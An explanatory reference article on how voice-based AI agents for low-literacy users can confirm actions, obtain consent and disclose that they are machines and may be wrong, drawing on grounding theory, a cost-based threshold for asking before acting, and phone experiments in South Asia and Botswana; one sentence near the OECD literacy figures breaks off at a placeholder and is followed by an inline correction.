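# Confirmation, consent and disclosure for voice-first AI agents serving low-literacy users

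## What changes when the user cannot read the output

A voice agent is an AI system that takes speech as input, decides what to do, and answers in speech. It can also act through software tools such as a payment service or a clinic's register. Voice agents appeal to people who cannot read because they can ask for something in their own words, without filling in a form. For *Making Voices Heard*, a design brief for India's Centre for Internet and Society, Naidu interviewed designers of voice products in the early 2020s. Companies saw voice as a way to reach people with low literacy, and many wanted to offer banking to rural customers.

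Moving money, joining a health programme and following medical advice all have consequences, and the usual safeguards are written, such as the amount on the screen, the terms above the button and the receipt. When the user cannot read them, the agent must provide these safeguards aloud. It must check what it heard, get the user's informed consent, and make clear that it is a machine and may be wrong.

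### How many adults cannot read

The official definition of literacy, in the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), requires only that a person can read, write and understand one short, simple sentence about daily life. By that measure, 88% of the world's adults were literate in 2024, up from 86% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The rate in sub-Saharan Africa was 69%. There are 93 literate women for every 100 literate men worldwide, and 84 in both sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia.

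In 2024, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy, two-thirds of them women. This figure comes from *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and UNDP's *The words that change lives* still used it in September 2026. The UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* page gives 754 million for 2024, but the difference of about 2% is small compared with the errors in the underlying data.

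Most countries measure literacy by having a census taker ask people whether they can read and write, without testing them, and often one person answers for the whole household. Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* points out that someone can "write" a name by drawing a familiar shape. Data For India's *How India measures literacy* describes a 2004–05 national survey that used both methods and found 69% literate by asking, but 63.4% when respondents had to read from a card.

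In a 1991 Indian survey, enumerators followed up with people who had no more than primary schooling and whom a household member had called literate. More than 10% of them said they were not literate. The enumerators tested the rest, and only 70% could read and write with comprehension. So at most 63 of every 100 people in this group were literate.

Coverage is also patchy. In *SDG 4.6.2*, a presentation for the UNESCO institute, Montoya counts 112 countries (53.8% of the total) with any adult literacy figure from 2015–2024. The institute estimates its regional averages with a statistical model. It seems safe to treat 739 million as a minimum.

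It is also the wrong threshold for anyone designing a phone service. Reading one sentence about daily life does not get a person through a privacy notice, and Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) warns that the official rate does not show whether someone can read health instructions. Rich countries with near-universal literacy on paper have plenty of adults who struggle at that level. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults directly. In the OECD_PLACEHOLDER

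[Correction: the placeholder marker above is a slip, and the unfinished sentence that holds it should be struck. The text continues here.]

The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that on average 31% of adults in member countries scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy in 2023. People at that level typically struggle to fill out a basic form or find a plainly stated fact in a short text.

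The UN definition counts people as literate if they can read in any language, even if they cannot read the language their receipt is written in. Language barriers limited 1.7% of respondents in the OECD survey to a short doorstep interview. Of these, 91% were immigrants and 31% had a post-secondary qualification. It is therefore more useful to define a low-literacy user as someone who cannot read the language of the service well enough to rely on its written output.

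### Numbers, phones and intelligence

A user who cannot read text may still read numbers. Medhi Thies (2014), in *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users*, reviewed a decade of design research, much of it from India, and reported that most participants could read numerals of up to three digits. Such users may therefore be able to use a keypad or read a displayed price. Nobody knows how far this holds worldwide, because national censuses do not systematically collect data on numeracy.

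Inexperience with technology is a separate problem from low literacy. Medhi Thies describes people who dialled every phone number by hand each time because the contact list was too hard to use, but also notes that literate people in the same poor communities were typically novices. People who go online also don't necessarily have the skills to do so safely. In the countries that supply data to the UN, median internet use is 92%, but only 57% of internet users have basic safety skills.

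Designers can badly misjudge low-literacy users' intelligence if they take low test scores as good evidence of low innate ability. Medhi Thies cites studies, mostly from North America and Western Europe, in which people with little schooling did worse on tests of memory, attention and language. But these tests partly measure what school teaches. Research on IQ suggests that more schooling raises scores, and a study of the Vai people in Liberia linked some skills to reading rather than to formal education.

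The findings still matter for speech because some of the tests were spoken, so switching from text to voice does not remove every effect of missing school. In one test, people had to repeat made-up words, which is close to what a caller must do with an unfamiliar drug name or payment reference.

### What a screen does for the user

A payment screen keeps the amount visible, so the user can count the zeros and recheck them before pressing the button. On a page of terms, a reader can skip to the fee or compare two clauses. Someone who is unsure can ask a relative to read the screen, and the receipt is still there a week later if the money never arrives.

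The listener has to follow speech at the agent's pace and in the agent's order, and remember the start of each sentence until its end. Speech is also gone once the agent has said it, so a relative who was not listening cannot check it. After the call, the user has only a memory of what the agent said, while the company may have a full recording.

A service can offer substitutes for reading, such as letting callers say "repeat" at any point, giving them a number where they can replay the agreement, or sending a text message for someone else to read out. All of these have drawbacks. A text message can reveal a bank balance or a pregnancy to the neighbour who reads it out, and a read-back (speaking a captured value back to the user for checking) can reveal the same information to anyone nearby if the phone is on loudspeaker. One designer told Naidu that people may not want to discuss health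 with a machine in public.

The same designer advised against voice for tasks that need a lot of editing, arguing that users cannot undo a voice action. That isn't always true, since a bank can build a spoken "cancel" command, but the user has to know it exists.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a caller says, "Send fifteen hundred to my sister Halima." In the conventional design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model interprets the text and chooses a tool, here a payment function with fields for the amount and the payee. The tool sends the request to the payment provider, which reports success or failure, or does not respond. The language model then writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

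Any of these steps can go wrong. The recogniser may wrongly produce "five hundred". The model may pick the wrong Halima from the contacts, or fill in the wrong amount from a perfect transcript. The provider may time out, or the synthesiser may garble a name. In most of these cases, the caller hears a fluent sentence that sounds no different from a correct one.

The worst case is a say/do mismatch, in which the agent says something different from what it did in the software. For example, it might say "I have sent fifteen hundred to Halima" after requesting a transfer of five hundred. A user who can read might catch the error on the receipt. Even a careful read-back won't protect a user who can't if the model composes it from the conversation, so the spoken amount has to come from the same field that the tool will send.

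The agent may also act too soon, for example when a caller says "fifteen hundred... no, wait, five hundred" and the agent begins to act before the correction. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technology, uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. A pause can indicate that the caller has stopped talking, but the caller may still be deciding.

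Xu and colleagues also separate events that a simple "Done!" does not distinguish. Choosing a tool is different from running it, and running it does not prove that the money moved. The agent has to compare the resulting state with what the user wanted, repair any mismatch and report the outcome.

Newer speech-to-speech systems use a single model to take in and produce audio, without relying on an intermediate text transcript. They can keep tone of voice, which a transcript loses, and some can listen while they talk. Moshi, one such model, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds. Engineers have a harder time finding where a decision went wrong in these models, although Moshi's internal text stream gives them a partial view. With the older chain, they can inspect the output of each stage if the operator has kept it, but the caller cannot see inside either design.

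Interactive voice response (IVR) systems are older and simpler than voice agents. They are automated phone services that play recorded or synthetic speech and take key presses or short spoken answers. With touch-tone input ("press 1 to send money"), the system cannot misrecognise an accent, and a programmer has fixed each path in advance. Callers can still press the wrong key or lose their place in the menu, but an IVR system, unlike a voice agent, cannot give an unscripted account of what it has done.

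### Four acts, and what a "yes" is worth

Four kinds of speech do the work of the missing screen.

| Act | What it has to achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming an action | The agent has the request right before it acts | "You want to send fifteen hundred shillings to Halima. Is that right?" |
| Obtaining consent | The user understands the terms and freely agrees to them | "The clinic will keep your name and call you every week. Do you agree?" |
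| AI disclosure | The user knows that the speaker is a machine | "I am a computer program, not a nurse." |
| Uncertainty disclosure | The user knows that an answer may be wrong, and how far to rely on it | "I am not sure this medicine is safe for you. Ask the nurse before you take it." |

Explicit confirmation is a separate question that the user must answer before the agent goes on, such as "Did you say fifteen hundred?" Implicit confirmation includes what the agent understood in the next question, as in "Sending fifteen hundred to Halima. From savings or from your wallet?" The implicit form is quicker, but the user has to notice any error and interrupt. An answer of "savings" doesn't show that the caller checked the amount.

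An explicit "yes" is better evidence, but only about the question the agent asked. A caller who says yes to "Did you say fifteen hundred?" has confirmed a number, but has not agreed to a fee that nobody mentioned. Valid consent also does not guarantee a correct enrolment. A mother may fully understand a health programme and want to join it, but the agent may enter the wrong due date.

A "yes" is even less reliable for the two disclosures. "I am a computer program, do you understand?" invites a yes from anyone who wants to get on with the call. A caller may also say yes to a warning about a medicine and then take the medicine anyway because the agent sounded confident. The success of a disclosure depends on what the caller believes and does afterwards.

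A false yes is a "yes" from someone who misheard the question, did not understand it or did not agree. Some callers say "yes, yes" only to show that they are listening, and a system that accepts speech while it is talking has to distinguish this from an answer. On a shared phone, the person who says yes may not be the account holder.

Bundling several requests into one question makes all of this worse. "Shall I send fifteen hundred to Halima, with a fee of twenty, and remember her for next time?" asks for a confirmation and two consents, and a "yes" cannot show which of them the caller understood. Three separate questions would be clearer, but each takes time and patience, so an agent also needs a rule for when a question is worth asking.

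## Theory: when an agent should ask before it acts

In every conversation, people decide whether to check their understanding, mostly without noticing. Psychologists call this process grounding. Speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, proposed that people stop when they have enough evidence of understanding for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, apply the same standard and explain that people need one because understanding is never perfect. For example, someone who half-hears a joke may let it go, but will ask again about a half-heard account number.

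People look for positive signs that they've been understood, such as an "uh huh", steady attention or a reply that makes sense, rather than relying on the absence of complaints. A sensible reply is usually strong evidence, because it is hard to answer a question you haven't understood. "Yes" is an exception, since it fits almost any yes/no question.

Numbers and names need stricter checks. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time, and operators always broke long numbers into short groups. In another conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, the listener repeats "forty-nine" as "forty-one" and the speaker corrects it at once. An agent that reads a number back gives the caller the same chance to correct it. They also list spelling as a way to get a name exactly right, but that is little use to a caller who can't spell.

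According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise their combined effort, and the medium changes what takes effort. On the phone, for example, neither side can see a puzzled face. The two sides can also want different amounts of evidence of understanding. A father teaching a five-year-old to use a machine may keep testing long after the child feels ready. A voice agent can instead require less evidence than the caller does, if it accepts a "yes" from a caller who is still confused.

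None of this specifies how much evidence an agent needs before it transfers fifteen hundred shillings. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) treats grounding as a decision problem. The system estimates how likely it is to have understood, then weighs the drawbacks of asking against the consequences of being wrong.

### Three policies

Under a **confirm-everything** policy, the agent reads back each item and waits for a yes. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on accurately measuring the agent's uncertainty. It is also predictable, so callers have only one routine to learn.

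Danieli and Gerbino, in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared two versions of an Italian train-timetable phone service in 1993, when the recogniser got only 52–60% of words right. One version used explicit confirmation and the other used mostly implicit confirmation. In the first trial, with 20 people who had never used a computerised phone service, experts judged 78% of the explicit version's utterances appropriate, against 49% of the implicit version's. The versions differed in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to confirmation alone. They call the explicit strategy "robust and safe", but it made calls longer. In their example, the system recognises "Torino" as "Trento" and needs five questions to establish the two cities.

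Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, guidance from a speech-software company, says unnecessary confirmation can make an interaction up to twice as long. It suggests confirming related items together. That saves time when every item is right, but a "no" doesn't show which item is wrong. Two of the five questions in the Italian example were needed to identify the wrong item.

A subtler drawback is that if the agent is nearly always right, callers may learn to say "yes" without listening.

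An agent that **confirms by risk and confidence** asks only when it is unsure or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Bohus and Rudnicky (2007) describe two contrasting systems in *Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces*. A public bus-information line in Pittsburgh confirmed every item, and 43% of caller utterances led to an explicit confirmation. A room-booking system asked only when its confidence was low, and the figure was 18%. The bus line had more reason to be careful because it misunderstood 31% of utterances, compared with 19% for the booking system.

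Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, used data to estimate how much effort misunderstandings and clarifying questions add to a dialogue. Sixteen Swedish speakers used a spoken guide to find their way around a virtual city, and Skantze measured effort in syllables because the total number spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction. Misunderstanding the destination added about 262 syllables to a dialogue, while a clarifying question and its answer took only a few, so the system should almost always check the destination. But if a user mentioned a two-storey building, the system did best to accept or ignore that detail and never ask about it.

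**An agent can act without asking each time if it has a standing permission.** The user gives this consent once, within set limits. For example, a caller might allow payments of up to two hundred shillings a day to Halima and nobody else. Payment mandates work this way. The user can decide calmly, perhaps with a trusted relative listening, instead of at the end of a hurried call. The limit also caps the loss from any one mistake, even one the caller would have missed in a read-back.

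But permission for a type of payment doesn't show that the agent heard this one correctly. If the agent hears "fifty" when the user said "fifteen", a spending limit won't catch the mistake when both amounts are under it. And if the original consent was a false yes, the user hasn't really agreed to any of the later payments made under it.

Which policy is best depends on the numbers, and a simple model shows how.

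### The action threshold

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, compare the average result of acting with the average result of asking. Their model has four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action is what an authorised user intended.
- *G* is the gain if the action is right.
- *C* is the cost if it is wrong, which is higher for actions that are hard to undo.
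- *κ* (kappa) is the effort of asking, for the user.

If the agent acts at once, it gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *C* otherwise, for an average of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If it asks, and the answer clears up all doubt, it ends up with *G* − *κ*. Asking therefore costs *κ* every time and saves *G* + *C* whenever the agent would have been wrong: the loss it avoids plus the gain it still gets. Acting is at least as good when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*) is no more than *κ*, or in other words when

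*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *C*)

If *G* = 1 and *κ* = 0.3, the burden of a question is about a third of the task's value to the user. For an action that is easy to undo, with *C* = 1, the agent should act without asking if it is at least 85% sure. For an action with *C* = 10, it needs to be 97% sure. The same evidence can therefore be enough to read out a balance without asking, but not enough to send money.

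The policies are easier to compare by their thresholds. Confirming everything means setting the threshold at 1. A standing permission with a low limit reduces *C* and so lowers the threshold.

Latif and colleagues also simulated 200,000 requests, 40% of them high-risk with *C* = 10. The best policy was to confirm every high-risk action. The formula gave almost the same result, because the agent was sure enough to skip the question in fewer than 1% of high-risk cases. When high-risk requests were rarer, or questions carried a larger penalty, more selective rules did better. Agents can also ask too often. One automated search for the highest average score produced an agent that never acted and asked 78% of the time.

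The simulation supports a fairly simple design in which the agent always checks payments and enrolments but mostly doesn't check requests for information. However, the simulation used assumed success rates for questions and didn't test them with real users.

### Hearing the words is not enough

For *p* to be high, three things must all be true: the speaker was talking to the agent, the speaker had the authority to make the request, and the agent heard the content correctly. The chance that all three are true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Latif and colleagues call this limit the evidence bound.

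Suppose a daughter picks up her mother's phone and asks for a transfer. The agent is 99% sure of the words but only 60% sure that the voice is the mother's. Then *p* is at most 0.6, even if the transcript is perfect.

*p* is usually lower than the bound. If the agent is 95% sure of each condition, and the three are independent, then *p* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. That is just above the threshold for *C* = 1 but well below the threshold of 0.973 for *C* = 10. To reach 0.973, the agent would have to be about 99.1% sure of each condition.

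A read-back mainly tests the third condition. If the agent asks the daughter "Did you say fifteen hundred?", she can truthfully say yes whether or not she is allowed to make the payment, so the agent has to check authority in some other way, such as with a PIN. Voice matching helps only partly, because it indicates who is speaking but not whether that person may make this payment. In tests on recorded audio, Latif and colleagues also found that evidence about who was speaking to whom mattered more than confidence in the transcript.

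Timing also matters, because a caller may still be correcting the amount. In a separate simulation, an agent that acted immediately used the uncorrected words in 39% of high-risk requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of the utterance before taking high-risk actions cut this to 2.4% and added less than half a second to the average delay.

### When callers say yes to mistakes

The threshold applies only if asking always works. Latif and colleagues also consider questions that fail because the user answers vaguely or hangs up, in which case the agent does nothing. Such a failure is fairly harmless, since the money stays where it is. If one question in five fails this way, and doing nothing on a genuine request costs 0.5, the threshold for *C* = 10 drops only from 0.973 to 0.945.

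When a caller gives a false yes by confirming a wrong reading, the agent acts on the mistake. The following extension of Latif and colleagues' work, which is original to this reference, accounts for this. Let *f* be the false-yes rate, the share of wrong readings that callers confirm. Assume that callers always confirm correct readings and that the agent can repair any error they catch at no extra cost.

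If the reading is right, asking yields *G* − *κ*, as before. If it is wrong, the caller catches the error with probability 1 − *f*, and the agent still gains *G*. With probability *f* the caller says yes and the action costs *C*. Either way the question has used up *κ*. So a question now saves *G* + *C* only when the agent is wrong and the caller notices, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The agent should act without asking when

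*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / ((1 − *f*)(*G* + *C*))

With *G* = 1 and *κ* = 0.3, the thresholds are:

| False-yes rate | Easy to undo (*C* = 1) | Hard to undo (*C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | Never ask | 0.727 |

The threshold falls as callers miss more errors, because a question that catches fewer errors is less worth the caller's time. An agent should be more careful with callers who can't catch its mistakes, but asking them this question doesn't protect them. Once *f* passes about 0.97, the question isn't worth asking even before the high-stakes action, however unsure the agent is.

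Even when acting at once is better than asking, errors can make its average value negative. If *p* = 0.9, *f* = 0.9 and *C* = 10, acting has an average value of −0.10 and asking has −0.29. The formula compares only these two options. When both values are negative, the agent needs a third option, such as a question that catches more errors, an action that the user can reverse, or a human who takes over the call.

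Experiments are needed to measure how high *f* is for low-literacy callers, but consent trials show that people do say yes without understanding. The nearest precedent in dialogue research is Skantze's city guide. When it confirmed a misheard word implicitly, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree?", users left 82% of the errors uncorrected. Skantze thinks that many didn't recognise these fragments as checks, partly because of their intonation. Those users let errors pass without saying yes to them, so explicit questions may well do better. Still, they were native speakers in a quiet experiment, so it would be unwise to assume that *f* is close to zero.

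Bohus and Rudnicky used callers' yes or no answers, as recognised by their systems, to label whether the system had understood the caller, then compared those labels with human judgements. The labels were right 90% of the time for room booking and 82.5% for the bus line, so a "yes" in the log doesn't prove that the agent got the request right. These figures don't measure *f*, because they also include wrong noes and answers that the recogniser misrecognised.

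### A misheard payment, worked through

The caller in the earlier example wants to send fifteen hundred to Halima, but the agent has heard "five hundred". It is 90% sure of its reading, and it is right about requests like this one 90% of the time. A wrong payment is hard to undo, so *C* = 10. Half of callers would say yes to a wrong amount.

The threshold is 0.945, so the agent should ask. Out of 1,000 such requests, it mishears 100. Callers catch 50 of these errors and the agent repairs them. The other 50 go through, so 5% of payments are wrong even after every caller has confirmed. This is half the error rate of acting without asking, but it is still too high for a safe payment service.

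The log now contains 950 yeses to the first read-back, of which 900 are sound, so the agent should be about 94.7% sure after a yes. *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) made the same point more generally. Its method uses the caller's answer to update the system's confidence, and it significantly outperformed the rules most systems used at the time.

Asking the same question again is not worth the effort, because 94.7% is just above the threshold. The calculation assumes that a second read-back would catch half of the remaining errors, which is optimistic because people who said yes to the wrong amount once will probably do it again.

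The table compares the other options. The false-yes rates and effort costs in the last three rows are illustrative.

| What the agent does | Wrong payments per 1,000 | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 100 | −0.10 |
| Asks for a yes or no (*f* = 0.5, *κ* = 0.3) | 50 | 0.15 |
| Asks a better question (*f* = 0.1, *κ* = 0.6) | 10 | 0.29 |
| Hands over to a human who catches every error (*κ* = 0.6) | 0 | 0.40 |
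| Acts without asking, but the payment is easy to reverse (*C* = 1) | 100 before reversals | 0.80 |

A better question is worth asking here even if it takes twice the effort. The agent could ask "How much should Halima get?", which "yes" doesn't answer. The caller has to say the amount again, and the agent can compare it with what it heard the first time. But it could mishear the amount the same way both times, especially if it has trouble with the caller's accent.

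Reversal looks like the best option by a wide margin, but it only helps if the caller finds out about the mistake in time. A caller who can't read the receipt may not learn that Halima got the wrong amount until Halima phones to complain. If the cancellation window has closed by then, the cost is still 10. A reversible payment for these users therefore needs a spoken notice, and perhaps a delay long enough for the recipient to reply.

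### Where the assumptions may fail

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent knows *p*. An agent is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. If it reports 98% in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, it will skip the question and send one in ten of those payments wrongly.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains why speech recognisers make it hard for an agent to decide when to ask. Recognisers' confidence scores are often badly calibrated, and a score attached to each recognised word can't flag a word that the recogniser dropped. If "fifteen hundred" becomes "fifteen", the remaining word can still get a high score. Peng and colleagues trained separate detectors for dropped words, poor sound and unfamiliar speech. The detector for unfamiliar speech caught 70% of errors on financial calls but only 48% on accented English, and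 a service for poor or rural callers is likely to encounter accented speech.

The cause of an error also affects which question to ask. A caller on a noisy street can repeat the request or move somewhere quieter. Repeating an unfamiliar name does little to help, and Peng and colleagues suggest asking the caller to explain or spell it. For a caller who can't spell, the agent could play back the names of saved contacts. Peng and colleagues used a language model and a synthetic voice in place of the user in their evaluation, so it gives no false-yes rate for real people.

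Penalising risky mistakes more heavily gives some protection against overconfidence. When Latif and colleagues made the simulated recogniser overconfident, agents that ignored risk got about 7% of high-risk actions wrong. Calibrated or tuned agents that took risk into account got at most 0.3% wrong, because they still asked about nearly all of those actions.

The extension's assumptions also favor asking too much. They include no penalty for repairs, and in Skantze's data users failed to confirm a third of correct readings. Suppose each repair carries the same penalty as another question, and each unconfirmed correct reading needs one repair. In the payment example, the advantage of asking over acting then shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.15. Asking is still better, but it would not be if the agent were slightly more confident. The false-yes rate won't be constant either. It could rise with every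 extra question in a call, so a service should measure it separately for each type of question and caller.

Latif and colleagues admit that designers can usually describe the costs only in words such as "hard to undo". Losing fifteen hundred shillings may be a nuisance to one caller and a week's food to another. The costs also depend on whose loss the designer counts. A company that doesn't refund mistakes may treat a wrong payment as *C* = 1, and at 90% confidence the formula then favours sending the money without asking. For the caller, who bears the loss, *C* may be 10 or more, in which case the agent should ask.

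## Experiments with low-literate callers

A read-back only protects callers who notice when it is wrong, and hardly anyone has measured how often low-literacy users notice such errors. The closest evidence comes from a few phone experiments, mostly in India and Pakistan. Researchers gave people a task, such as sending money or answering a survey, and compared speech, keypads, text and human operators. The automated systems could do much less than a voice agent, but the experiments show where callers get stuck. One team also counted how many errors a confirmation prompt caught.

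### Sending money by text, voice and pictures

Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, asked 58 people to send 400 rupees to a sibling who urgently needed it. The participants lived in five Bangalore slum communities and could at most write their names, read isolated words and do simple sums. Each tried one of three versions of the interface without training. An experimenter in the room gave encouragement or a reminder when someone was stuck, and counted these prompts.

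| Version | Finished the transfer | Average time | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text menus in Kannada | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Voice menus in Kannada | 13 of 18 (72%) | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Drawings with recorded instructions | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

The figures for time and prompts include only people who finished. Those who finished the voice version were quick because it felt like an ordinary phone call. People using the drawings had to press keys, and many were afraid of breaking the phone.

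All seven callers who had used an automated voice service before completed the voice task, compared with six of the 11 who hadn't. Some of those who failed did not understand what mobile banking was, and others did not know terms such as "account summary" even in their own language. A few mistook the recording for a real person and kept answering "What Sir?" or "Yes Sir".

That "Yes Sir" would be dangerous in a payment service. After the main menu, the system mostly asked for numbers and yes/no answers, so a speech recogniser could have mistaken the politeness for approval. The experiment used no recogniser. Instead, a hidden experimenter listened to the caller and chose which recording to play, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The 72% completion rate was therefore measured with a human listener and a helper in the room, and it doesn't show whether callers would have noticed a wrong amount.

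The comparison with drawings isn't entirely fair to voice, because the drawings group watched a video that acted out how mobile banking works, while the voice group only heard an explanation. Callers also had to listen to the experimenter and the phone at the same time. Six of ten women finished the voice task, compared with seven of eight men, and women took about twice as long. There was no such gap with the drawings. The groups are tiny, but anyone planning a voice service for mothers should check whether the difference recurs.

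### Speech against the keypad

Two experiments published in 2009 had opposite results on whether a keypad or speech suits low-literate callers better. A keypad might suit them better because it removes the risk of misrecognition.

Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, tested a phone service for farming advice with 45 farmers in Gujarat, 73% of whom had less than an eighth-grade education. One group spoke single-word commands and the other pressed keys. The keypad group completed 74% of tasks and the speech group 61%. Of the keypad users, 81% said they had no trouble giving input, compared with 38% of speech users.

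The recogniser got 94% of commands right, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one mistake over four commands. Callers found mistakes hard to recover from. They completed 42% of tasks in which the recogniser made an error and 67% of those without one. The keypad's completion rate was 74%, so misrecognition probably doesn't fully explain why voice did worse. Callers also found single-word commands unnatural. Someone who said "I want to ask a question" instead of "question" got an apology and a yes/no question.

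Farmers with at least an eighth-grade education did slightly better with speech, at 81% against 73%. Patel and colleagues suspect that less educated callers have more trouble recovering from recognition errors. If so, a recogniser's average error rate will understate how much its errors harm the people who most need a voice service.

*Speech vs. touch-tone* (Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues, 2009) found that community health workers in Pakistan did significantly better with speech than with a keypad. This held for both low-literate and literate workers, although literacy affected success with either method. In the National Academies' *Phase 3 (2007 Deadline)*, the project's funders describe tests with 23 health workers in the town of Umarkot. Users of an earlier version preferred listening to reading but had trouble absorbing long recorded passages.

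Botswana offers a useful third case. Grover, Plauche and colleagues (2009), in *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems*, tested a health line with semi-literate and low-literate users. A hidden person did the recogniser's job, so recognition errors could not affect the result. In a talk about the Gujarat experiment, Patel and colleagues set these studies side by side:

| Study | Recognition accuracy | Training | More tasks completed with | Users preferred |
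|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Gujarat | 94% | No | Keypad | Neither |
| Sherwani and colleagues, Pakistan | 93% | Yes | Speech | Neither |
| Grover and colleagues, Botswana | 100% (human) | Yes | No significant difference | Keypad |

The Gujarat and Pakistan systems recognised speech almost equally accurately, so recogniser quality can't explain why their results differ. Training is a more likely explanation. *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities*, a review chapter, reports that the Pakistani group's speech service performed well after health workers had completed tutorials with a human guide. Those workers also knew the subject, while the farmers in Gujarat had to place a question under one of nine crops and one of six topics. But callers in Botswana had both training and perfect recognition, and speech gave them no advantage. None of the three experiments varied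 training on its own, so its effect remains uncertain.

The Gujarat result is more relevant to a payment line that strangers call for the first time. A health programme that enrols people in person could offer the kind of tutorial the Pakistani health workers had.

Speech did better in a later comparison, in which rural women in North India could answer survey questions in natural speech. *Costs and Benefits of Conducting Voice-based Surveys Versus Keypress-based Surveys* (2021) reports that the women strongly preferred speaking, and that accuracy was comparable to the keypad for most types of question. This suggests that some of the earlier dislike of speech was a dislike of one-word commands, although the callers and tasks also differed. *Avaaj Otalo* (Patel, Chittamuru and colleagues, 2010) reports that when the Gujarat service went live, its 51 users still preferred keys.

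### A human operator for comparison

In their other experiment, Medhi and colleagues compared two text methods with a live operator. Thirteen health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat reported a patient's temperature, weight, cough and other signs by filling in an electronic form, sending a coded text message and dictating them to the operator by phone. All of them could read and had practised until they could do each task perfectly.

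The error rate was 4.2% of entries for forms, 4.5% for text messages and 0.45% for the operator. The operator made one error, while copying an answer into a spreadsheet. With about 220 entries, the operator's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%.

Small error rates add up when a record has many fields. At 4.2% per entry, about 38% of forms with 11 entries would contain at least one mistake. Medhi and colleagues judged 12 of the experiment's 26 errors to be dangerous to the patient. A trained person could have spotted only one of those 12 from the data, since a severe cough entered as mild, for example, looks valid. The team's partners had planned to use electronic forms in a tuberculosis programme, but switched to an operator.

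The operator read answers back, for example by repeating a temperature or asking "That is Pavathi, right?" Every operator call included these checks, so their effect can't be separated from the other advantages of a human operator, who can hear hesitation and explain a question. Calls took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, compared with about 1 minute 40 seconds for the text methods, and only one participant liked the operator best. Many participants complained about bad phone connections.

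Humans also did better in a much larger study of 12,017 people in rural Pakistan. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) found that human interviewers largely outperformed automated calls on survey quality.

### How many errors a confirmation catches

Chakraborty, Medhi and colleagues (2013), in *Man versus Machine*, compared a live operator with an IVR system and measured the effect of confirmation. They gave Bengali-speaking drivers the same 25-question job interview twice, once by IVR and once with an operator, in random order. If the answers differed, they asked the driver why. They counted an error only if the driver said the IVR answer was wrong.

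Of the 31 drivers contacted, 20 finished both interviews. These 20 gave 500 answers by IVR, with 20 errors, a rate of 4.0% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.1%).

For numbers and some other answers, the system played back what it had stored ("you said that your age is 36"), and the driver pressed 1 to keep the answer or 2 to change it. Chakraborty and colleagues used the recorded calls to work out how many errors there would have been if every first answer had stood. They found 32, compared with the actual 20, so confirmation cut the error rate from 6.4% to 4.0%, a reduction of 37.5%.

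The overall figure hides a large difference between types of question, which their counts make it possible to work out:

| Type of answer | Answers | Errors without confirmation | Errors with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit number | 140 | 19 | 7 |
| Recorded speech | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Yes/no (never confirmed) | 220 | 7 | 7 |
| Multiple choice (some confirmed) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 32 | 20 |

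Confirmation prevented 12 errors, all in multi-digit numbers, where the error rate fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. No driver changed a correct number to a wrong one. This is encouraging for payments, because amounts are usually multi-digit numbers.

In the same counts, 7 of the 19 wrong numbers passed confirmation, so a rough estimate of the false-yes rate is 37%. The earlier payment example assumed 50%. At 37%, it would produce 37 wrong payments per 1,000 instead of 50.

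With only 19 errors, the true rate could be from about 16% to 62%. The wrong numbers also came from the drivers' own key presses, not from a machine mishearing them, and callers who know what they said may catch a machine's mistake more easily than their own. But the drivers were taking part in a paid study and heard a clear recording in their native language, so ordinary callers might catch fewer errors.

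The seven surviving errors came from only four drivers. One, aged 40, typed the example age from the instructions instead of his own, and the confirmation step did not catch it. He did the same with two other numbers. Another driver typed 80,000 instead of 8,000 for his salary, noticed at once, and wrongly believed he had fixed it with his phone's cancel key. Some callers seem much more likely than others to let errors through, which is another reason not to rely on a second read-back. A service could instead detect callers who repeat its examples and transfer them to a human.

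Confirmation caught none of the six silent recordings among the spoken answers. If these are included, 13 of 25 wrong answers passed confirmation. An agent can detect silence itself and shouldn't rely on the caller to report it.

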